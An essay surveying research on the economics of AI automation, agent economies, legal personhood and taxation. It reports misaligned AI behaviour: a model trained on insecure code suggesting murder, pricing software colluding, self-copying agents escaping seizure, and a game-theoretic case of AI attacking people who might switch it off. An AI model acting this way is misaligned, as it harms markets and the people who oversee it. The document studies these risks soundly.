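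She may also keep most of the money. If she spends an hour on each set of accounts at £40 an hour, and the software costs £10 per set, she receives 80 per cent of the total although the software does nine tenths of the tasks. Cheaper software would raise her share. But unless customers want ten times as many accounts, some of her colleagues will have to leave, and if they compete with her for the remaining work, her pay may fall.

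Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the others are. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an example from Charles Jones. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

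How much the weak links matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as the accountant did. At one or above, an unlimited supply of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a value of 0.3.

In one calculation, machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power of σ/(1 − σ). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it were 0.3. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a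 third of the economy. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by just under 20 per cent if σ were 0.3 and by 50 per cent if it were 0.5, and would more than triple output if it were 0.75.

These figures are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. Output rises much more if people can move to other tasks. Suppose that people do every task, that all tasks are alike, and that machines then take over 90 per cent of them with unlimited productivity. If everyone moves to the remaining tenth, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that output rises tenfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, about 27-fold when it is 0.3 and a hundredfold when it is 0.5. So the accountant cannot exceed the tenfold limit, but an economy can, by making do with less of whatever is scarce.

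Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on the past. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their later productivity growth if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. But Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for private business as a whole.

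Their model has three possible long-run outcomes, depending on how many tasks machines can eventually do.

| Tasks machines can eventually do | Labour share in the long run | Economic growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All but 3 per cent | Rises towards 100% | Slows to the rate at which people improve |
| Nearly all, with the human part shrinking forever | Stays at a little over 60% | Speeds up |
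| All, by a definite date | Falls to zero | Explodes |

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is nearly the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. An economist could not tell from the growth figures for 2080 whether people will end up with all of the income or none of it. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

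In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks that economists expect less growth than AI researchers do largely because they take bottlenecks so seriously. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. People can therefore agree that bottlenecks exist and still disagree about how quickly machines will overcome them.

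### If machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do harder and harder tasks. If there is a hardest task, machines can eventually do every task, and wages collapse. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages may rise forever.

Wages can also collapse while many tasks still need people. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of every task, and has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of another 300. If machines can do 60 per cent of the tasks, dividing the total capacity evenly would require 160 people for the other 40 per cent. There are only 100, so workers are scarce and well paid. If machines learn to do 80 per cent, the remaining tasks require only 80 people. The other 20 must compete with machines, and because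 they would take any better-paid job held by the 80, everybody's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same amount of work.

Wages can recover if investors build more machines. Once the machines can do as much as 900 workers, the tasks that only people can do would ideally employ 200 people, but there are still only 100. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

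Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, automation continues roughly as it has, and wages keep rising. In the second and third, machines can do everything within twenty years and within five years, respectively. The economy grows up to about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse. In the fourth, machines quickly take over a large group of tasks and then progress slows, so wages collapse and later recover. They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing.

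*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. It doesn't assume that AI will do the work cheaply. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes £30 of computing power, an employer may still pay her up to £30 an hour, even if software could do the whole job.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. He suggests that energy production is a bottleneck and that hospitality is supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it doesn't make them rich, because employers would switch to computers if wages rose above the cost of the computing power needed to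 replace them.

The labour share then falls towards zero because computing power grows and the number of people hardly does. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 figure of about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would together perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. In his model, people's share of income cannot exceed their share of the combined computing power of brains and computers. On the 2023 figure that limit is almost 100 per cent, but it falls to half once the computers' power has doubled between 16 and 23 times. This assumes that AI needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, and nobody knows whether it does.

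Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI, because workers could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and carry on as before. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers can't escape that way because they need buildings and equipment, which they would have to pay more to rent once AI could use them too. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if people need other scarce resources, but expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful. Even if he is right about total wages, some groups of workers can still end up much worse off.

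His examples of likely bottlenecks include decision-making, while he lists judicial work as supplementary. If this is correct, people might continue to hear court cases long after machines had begun making most of an economy's decisions. (Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

### Handing over decisions

Income is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's future, a few tasks always need people, and people earn nearly all income. But those tasks might be teaching kindergarten and comforting patients with dementia, while software chooses suppliers and sites for new factories. In Restrepo's future, people earn almost none of the income from work, but they could still own the computers and decide how to use them.

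*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) treats choosing what to do as one of the weak links. Computers can carry out enormous calculations almost instantly, he writes, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. But deciding is also a task, and a firm can delegate it. A shop might let software suggest its orders, then place orders below £500, then choose the suppliers and negotiate with them. It could do the same with hiring, first letting software sort applications and eventually letting it make the offers.

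*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Zhong of who should make the final decision when several people or programs handle a case in turn. The model divides each one's chance of correcting an existing error by its chance of introducing a new one, and puts the one with the highest ratio last.

Suppose that one in five of a bank's loan decisions starts out wrong. A loan officer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. Software corrects 60 per cent and spoils 3 per cent. If the software checks the officer's decisions, 8.9 per cent end up wrong. The software alone would leave 10.4 per cent wrong, and a final check by the officer would raise that to 10.7 per cent. The bank may still want her signature for legal reasons, but it would make slightly fewer mistakes if she signed without changing the software's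 decisions.

This works when the bank can measure errors, which it can do fairly soon, at least for the loans it makes. A company deciding whether to build a factory may wait ten years to learn whether it was right, and even then it won't know how the alternative would have turned out. The company is therefore likely to leave such decisions to people for longer than routine purchases, even if software would already make better ones.

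### Why AI agents may not behave like textbook agents

Economics textbooks describe agents who know what they want and choose the best option available. Hadfield and Koh caution against assuming that AI agents will fit this description better than people do just because developers train them to pursue objectives. Developers can't fully specify what they want, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen, so we can't be sure what the agent is pursuing. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and it then also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

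Hadfield and Koh also cite tests of strategic economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024 did only 33 per cent better than guessing. That result is now out of date, but we couldn't tell what an agent was trying to achieve from how well it reasoned.

A mistake that is harmless when one shopper makes it can distort a whole market if every agent makes it. Suppose a thousand people each misjudge what a kettle is worth to them by about £1, some too high and some too low. Their average error will be around 3p. If a thousand copies of the same software all overvalue the kettle by £1, the average error is still £1, and shops will overestimate how much people value it. A seller could also profit by finding out what makes the software overvalue a kettle.

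Bargaining could also go wrong because owners may be able to make their AI agents as stubborn as they like. People often benefit from sending a stubborn negotiator, but if a deal would create £100 of benefit and both sides instruct their agents to accept no less than £60, there will be no deal and both will lose.

Pricing software can have the opposite problem of cooperating too well. In simulations, independent programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. One explanation is that they stop trying low prices too early. Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. A study found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both seemed to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from price movements.

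AI agents might also change the size of firms. Managers struggle to run very large firms partly because information travels slowly between people and employees may shirk. Copies of an AI agent could share what they learn almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh therefore think that an economy of many specialised firms could turn, perhaps suddenly, into one with a few large firms operating in many industries. A small number of owners or AI models might then make many of the decisions.

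One extreme result comes from a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines make too many copies of themselves, and because nobody can reliably tell them apart from the rest, they spread until the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and people have nothing left to consume. The model shows that machines could take over production without being clever or wanting power, though in reality people might notice the shortage of goods and intervene.

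### How much software already decides

Software has been making large numbers of financial decisions for years. By most estimates, automated trading accounts for at least half of the volume in American shares. Hadfield and Koh note that it probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in around fifteen minutes. Most of that value returned the same day. Trading decisions are unusually easy to automate, because the goods are standardised and the result is a number. The owners also keep their authority over the programs, as in the imaginary investment fund.

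Outside finance, the evidence is mostly about whether firms use AI at all. In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they did, up from 18 per cent about eight months earlier. A plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices and a retailer whose software chooses its suppliers each count as one firm using AI. Because the figure is a share of firms rather than decisions, a few very large companies could automate most of their purchasing without changing it noticeably.

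*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) looks for signs that economic decisions are passing to machines and finds growth in AI investment, AI use and the electricity consumption of data centres. It could not measure the delegation itself because comparable worldwide data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI do not exist yet.

Some experiments have put AI in charge of a whole business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money. Anthropic says newer models did considerably better. Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages, though people make and serve the coffee.

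The café is better evidence than a written test, because its AI manager has to deal with real suppliers, staff and customers. But it doesn't show how often AI managers would succeed. Andon Labs also learns something and gets publicity even if the café loses money, whereas an ordinary café owner would need a profit. People at the company chose to open the café and can replace the manager, so they still hold the authority.

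In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether AI agents would form economic relationships without being told to. They created 24 small artificial worlds, each with six agents and lasting up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active. Agents could earn more by solving computer-security puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. They could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

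In a separate world without work, the agents talked and elected leaders but never gave each other anything. In the twelve main worlds with work, they made 86 transfers, some of them loans, and many went to agents about to run out of energy. When an elected agent could decide who got the puzzles, some candidates promised work in return for votes. Inequality was greater in those worlds, but agents took on more of the work.

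These agents were far from self-supporting. In the twelve main worlds they earned 944 units of energy, while the daily charge alone took about 2,400, so they ran mostly on what the researchers had given them at the start. Two of the twelve worlds had no transfers. The experiment shows that language models can lend and bargain when something depends on it, but not whether they could keep an economy going by themselves.

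### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could not safely expect governments and companies to keep serving them if machines took over most of the work and decisions. They think people are served partly because institutions depend on them. Employers need workers, companies need customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When rulers treat people badly enough, people can strike, emigrate or refuse to obey, and the rulers suffer for it. If AI did the work and paid the taxes, rulers would lose less when people resisted.

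All of this could happen even if machines always obeyed people. Suppose a government collects half its revenue from taxes on wages. As wages shrink, it comes to rely on taxing a few AI companies, so ministers have a stronger reason to listen to those companies when they disagree with voters about energy prices. The companies also have more money for lobbying, and AI may write much of what voters read about the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce each other in this way.

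Each step may also make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that keeps human managers when software would manage better will lose business, and a country that forbids the software may fall behind its neighbours. People could therefore lose control through a series of decisions they made freely and mostly benefited from at the time.

Oil states offer some evidence for the argument. Governments funded by oil need little from their citizens, and many of them are repressive. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has stayed one while saving much of the money for its citizens. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when they stop depending on people for money. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army, however, so it has never faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

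Rulers who need people's work also do not always treat them well. Slave owners depended on the work of the people they enslaved. And many countries look after pensioners whose work nobody needs, because they vote, have savings and have children who care about them. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that most pensioners earned those rights while they were working, and that younger relatives with jobs still help to protect them. It is hard to know how long the rights would last in a country where nobody's work was needed.

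A more hopeful objection is that AI systems that really did what people wanted would help them keep control. A voter could have an adviser smarter than any lobbyist, which would warn her when a new law threatened her interests. This would help most where people lose influence because they don't notice what is happening. It would help less where everybody understands the problem but has too much to lose by acting alone. An honest adviser might tell a firm's owner that people would have less power if every firm automated all its management, but that she will go bankrupt if she refuses to automate hers. To act on the warning, she would need a way to make her competitors refuse too.

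Weak links give people some time to arrange this. As long as essential tasks need human workers, those workers can withhold their labour, and a few thousand in the right jobs might have more bargaining power than millions had before. But they might use that power to protect themselves rather than everyone else, and employers would have a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

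## What rules would an economy of machine actors need?

If machines come to make most of an economy's decisions, they will start out under laws that people wrote for each other. When a builder agrees to mend a roof, his customer relies on several facts about him that the contract doesn't state. He is one person, with a name and an address. He wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. He works slowly enough for her to notice a mistake and stop him, and she can't copy him to do a second job at the same time.

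In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who asks an AI model to improve her internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that authorised the connection. A court would have to decide whether the original model and its copies were one actor or eighteen before it could decide which of them was at fault.

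Even people are identifiable only because governments registered them. Hadfield and Koh recall that the Qin rulers of ancient China imposed surnames so that they could tax and conscript people, and that an Athenian had to register in his father's village unit before he could own land or go to court. Governments could register software too, so the difficulty of identifying it may last only until somebody builds the registry, but deciding what counts as one entry will be harder.

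Punishment is a less clear case. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, and promotes a blockchain system to replace these penalties. But the point about fines holds only for an agent that owns nothing. Arbel and colleagues expect a competent agent to avoid a fine if it needs the money for its goals, whether or not it feels anything. Fines work only if the court fines the right agent and the agent's goals are stable enough for the loss to affect what it does next, and developers still can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing.

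Card companies typically charge at least 30 cents per payment, so an agent that bought one answer from another model for a tenth of a cent would pay 300 times the price in fees. A larger problem is that a fast program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices the first one.

### Three ways to treat a copy

When software copies itself, the law has to define the copy's status, a question that doesn't arise with human workers. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that we know only the economic institutions that suit humans. A service contract, for example, is designed for a single party who has the skill, owes the work, does it and receives the money. With software, a different party can fill each of these roles, so they think many workable institutions may exist that nobody has tried.

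Gurney and Morstatter built a small simulation to illustrate this and ran it under three sets of rules. Sixteen providers of route-planning software each had one exact copy, and eight customers posted 64 tasks.

| Rules | What the copy is | Who owes the work | Who is paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | A new business | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Licence | Extra capacity for the original's owner | A temporary program with no account | The original's owner | 24, plus 64 temporary programs |
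| Succession | A successor to the original | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever does the work | 40 |

The software did exactly the same things each time, planning the same routes and finishing at the same moments. Who owed what to whom depended entirely on the rules, so an engineer could not have worked it out even from a complete technical record.

The rules would matter a great deal if something went wrong, for example if a copy sent a lorry over a weak bridge. Under the new-supplier rules, the customer could claim only against the copy, which might have an empty account. Under the licence rules as they stand, the program that owed her the work never had an account and no longer exists, while the owner keeps the right to payment for any work that succeeds. Under the succession rules, she could at least turn to the original. The simulation didn't test any of this, since every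 task succeeded, and Gurney and Morstatter say it provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. They also accept that a wider search might lead back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that those institutions don't suit only humans.

### How a company became a legal person

Lawmakers have already created economic actors that have no body. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not take over Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Because the college existed in law as a corporation, it could have property and a contract of its own, and its charter was a contract that the state could not break.

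British law applies this separation even when one person owns almost all of a company. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that Salomon was liable for its debts. The House of Lords ruled in 1896 that the debts were the company's alone. The separation is useful because a company can keep a contract after its founder dies, its lenders know which assets they can claim, and investors can put in money without risking their houses.

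People do a company's thinking, and the law treats certain people's acts as the company's own. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. A court can question directors, make them pay for breaches of duty and, in serious cases, send them to prison. So the people who act for a company can fear punishment, even though the company itself can't.

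A rule about who sits on a company's board doesn't determine who actually makes the decisions, because directors can satisfy it while approving whatever their software recommends. Some kinds of American business don't need directors at all. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave the program to run the company alone. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this.

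### Trading rules that followed failures

Regulators have more experience of fast software in share trading than in any other part of the economy, and much of it came from accidents. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed, a fund manager's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, the program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

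Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and sold them on to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Then an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds, buyers returned and the price began to recover. In the shares themselves, Accenture briefly traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. (Prosecutors also blamed a trader in London who had been placing orders that he meant to cancel, and people still disagree about how much he contributed.)

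America already had *circuit breakers*, automatic pauses in trading that regulators introduced after the crash of 1987, but they applied to the whole market, and only a larger fall would have triggered them. Within weeks regulators added pauses for single shares whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. In November 2010 they adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

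The rule on checks was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last. Automated emails about the error went out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, new orders triggered old code on the eighth server, and Knight's system sent out more than four million orders while handling 212 from customers. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but this made them run the old code too. Investors had to rescue the firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, later fined it $12 million for inadequate checks.

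In this case the right kind of rule existed before the failure, but the firm hadn't followed it properly. Having a person with the authority to stop the program didn't guarantee safety either, because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute and the staff had no time to understand what they were changing. Automatic pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 of them interrupted trading, and many investors could not work out what their funds were worth.

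Trading is easier to police than most business because orders pass through a few exchanges, which can identify who sent them and refuse them. When an agent buys carrots from a thousand farms by email, its orders pass through no such checkpoint. Several of the proposals below are meant to provide a substitute.

### Whose agent was it?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety. Training drivers helps, but roads also need traffic lights, and cars need number plates. The paper suggests three tools for agents. *Identity binding* connects an agent's actions to a person or company. A *certificate* makes a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether anyone reviews its work. An *agent ID* identifies the particular running agent and can carry both.

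A carrot farm that received an order could then check the ID and see that the agent belonged to a supermarket and was allowed to spend up to £5,000. The owner's name needn't be public. An intermediary could hold it and reveal it only after a dispute, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators.

Each running agent needs its own ID, because many agents use the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a *model hash*, an identifier calculated from the model's internal numbers. The hash therefore can't be used to tell them apart.

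*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company had no standard way to use the attackers' traffic to identify OpenAI as the company responsible and ask it to intervene. The two companies investigated separately and identified the source only when they connected their findings. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim turn a record of an agent's actions into a request that the responsible company could quickly trace to the program behind them. Human hackers are just as hard to trace, but agents can act on many systems at once, sometimes without anyone intending harm.

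Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs have limits. Thieves can steal them, and leaked records could reveal what an agent's owner buys and from whom. Certificates can also be worthless. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found the certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones. IDs also do little good until many firms ask for them, whereas a firm that installs a way to undo its own agents' actions benefits immediately.

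Criminals are unlikely to register their agents properly. Websites could refuse agents without an ID, but only if they can tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program. IDs are therefore most useful against carelessness, which was the problem at Knight Capital.

Once an agent's owner is found, courts must still decide what he owes. Hadfield and Koh note that courts seldom hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control. An owner who tells an agent to make $1 million may have no idea how it will try. If the law excuses him, the victims bear the losses, but if it makes him pay for all the harm, some people will give up useful agents along with dangerous ones. Governments would also have to choose how long to keep an agent's record. If records expire, the penalty for cheating shrinks, but if they last forever, one accidental breach could ruin an agent, and customers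 might all choose the few with long, clean histories.

### A separate market for agents

Regulators could instead try to keep agents' dealings partly separate from everyone else's. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call this a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. They distinguish these economies by whether people designed them or they grew without a plan, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the outside world and vice versa. They think we are drifting towards a large, permeable agent economy that nobody designed.

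One way to partly insulate the human economy from the agent economy is to give agents their own currency and restrict its exchange for ordinary money. If prices among agents collapsed, the restriction would slow the spread of the damage but not stop it. For example, a firm that had kept next month's wages in agent currency would still be unable to pay its staff.

Agents with their own currency could also share scarce resources by auction. Two people's agents might want the same hotel room, and one could give up the room in return for currency to spend on something its owner wanted more. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting everyone with an equal amount, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They admit that equal money wouldn't make the auction fair if some people's agents were better at bidding.

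They also propose layered oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious trades, other programs could freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hard cases. Suppose agents make ten million trades a day and the overseers flag one in a thousand. If the programs can settle 95 per cent of those, people have 500 cases left. About thirty full-time reviewers could handle them at half an hour each. But the reviewers would never see a fraud that the first layer missed, and software would in effect decide nearly every case.

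Tomašev and colleagues raise the most serious difficulties themselves. A completely sealed market would be useless, since nobody outside could benefit from it. No single company or government controls how permeable the market is. A country that separated its agents strictly might lose businesses to one that didn't, so countries would have to agree on limits and keep to them.

### Letting AI systems own things and make contracts

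*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal is for future systems that are about as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals that people don't share. The argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

They model the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For people, attacking includes switching off or reprogramming a system with the wrong goals. The numbers below are invented, and the people's result is listed first.

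| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and both get 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off isn't credible, since people could break it later. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But the two sides could make many small contracts. People might, for example, supply computing power in exchange for a cancer drug.

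Suppose peaceful trade is worth another 5 to each side. Mutual peace then gives each 8, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0). Trade makes peace a sensible choice for two sides that trust each other, but it doesn't create that trust.

The argument also holds only if people have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a *comparative advantage* even if AI becomes better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade will be worthwhile, and people might earn very little from it. A stronger AI might also gain more from attacking. If a successful attack were worth 10, peace worth 8 would no longer be enough to prevent it.

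Rights of this kind could also help AI systems accumulate wealth and use it to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think people might gradually lose control in this way. Salib and Goldstein say these rights would not solve every problem and that AI systems would need legal duties too.

Together with Arbel, they have since designed a legal form that combines rights with an identifiable owner. Humans would own an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, but AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate, and the managing AI could give its subordinates limited versions. One might allow a subordinate to order stationery but not take out a loan. Anyone harmed by the A-corp could trace the act to its owners, and courts would not have to count the AI copies inside it.

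Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to become coherent over time, because the managing AI would have a reason to share control only with systems that shared its goals, and a company that chose badly would waste its money and fail. This is plausible, but a company can do a lot of damage before it fails. If it owns £1 million and could cause £50 million of harm, the threat of losing everything won't make it careful enough. Governments would have to require insurance or minimum capital, as they do for banks.

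### Personhood in parts

All these schemes give software some features of a legal person but not others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood has always worked this way. They treat it as a bundle of duties and rights that a society gives to something because doing so is useful. An AI system could be liable for damages without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

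They take their examples from existing law. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of campaigning by Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. The law gives the ship obligations to others and gives people obligations to the river, without requiring anyone to believe that either is conscious.

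Roman law offers a less comfortable precedent. A slave owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with, and was then liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent might similarly have to hold registered capital or insurance. The amount would matter a lot, because if an agent with a £10,000 fund caused £50,000 of damage, its victims could recover only a fifth of their losses.

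Requiring a responsible human for every agent would be simpler, but owners can die or hide. Leibo and colleagues, who think the requirement attractive at first sight, imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then does damage, no human is left to sue. A court could act against the program itself, as it can against a ship, by seizing its money and cancelling its registration.

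Seizing a program may not achieve much, because it could copy itself first and return under a new name. Dishonest businesspeople do something similar when they close a company to escape its debts and open another. Leibo and colleagues discuss two defences. Registrars could give every agent a permanent identity and demand a deposit that it would lose if it misbehaved, or they could register agents only as members of an organisation, with a supervisor who would also suffer if they did harm. Both defences depend on the companies that supply the underlying models refusing to serve unregistered agents, but an agent running on a freely downloadable model wouldn't need those companies.

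A strict registry could also tempt poor people to sell their identities to agents that would use them to pass as human. Owners could use their software's limited personhood to avoid liability, so a legislature that introduced it would have to specify when owners remained liable as well.

### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments also rely on people having wages to tax. In the United States, income tax on individuals and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what a government should tax instead if machines take over nearly all valuable work. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses.)

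*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the change into two stages. In the first, people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming, so the government can tax what they buy. The paper explains that the government should treat AI services that people use directly differently from AI that firms invest in. Value added tax already works roughly like this. A family pays it on a film subscription, but a drug company can usually reclaim it on laboratory equipment. A tax on all computing power would fall on both consumers and firms, making new medicines more expensive and discouraging investment.

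In the second stage, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of what the economy produces for their own purposes. Taxes on human consumption then cover a shrinking share of output, so the government might tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood analyse this as a problem of *optimal harvesting*, like deciding how much timber to take from a growing forest. Suppose AI systems own £100 billion and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year. A government that takes all the growth will collect £20 billion every year. If it collects nothing for ten years, their wealth will reach about £619 billion, and it can then collect £124 billion a year. Whether waiting is better depends on how soon people need the money, so the best tax rate depends on how heavily they discount the future.

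The comparison with a forest is useful but optimistic, because machine actors, unlike trees, could lobby against the tax or move abroad before it is due. A government that waited ten years would have to be sure that it could still collect the tax from systems six times as rich.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that governments shouldn't redesign their taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink. In its model, the labour share would have to fall sharply before revenue fell, because the economy keeps growing. For example, if the economy grows by 5 per cent in a year and the labour share starts at 60 per cent, total wages fall only if the share drops below about 57 per cent that year. After ten years of such growth, the share would have to be below about 37 per cent for total wages to be lower than at the start.

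This is a good reason not to expect an immediate fall in revenue. But steady revenue may not be enough for a government that has to support many more people without jobs. ITIF would rather spread AI through the economy and help workers retrain. That makes sense if people can find other jobs, but much less sense if machines can do those jobs too. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that earlier tax inventions, such as the modern income tax, followed large economic changes, sometimes belatedly.

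### Laws against AI personhood

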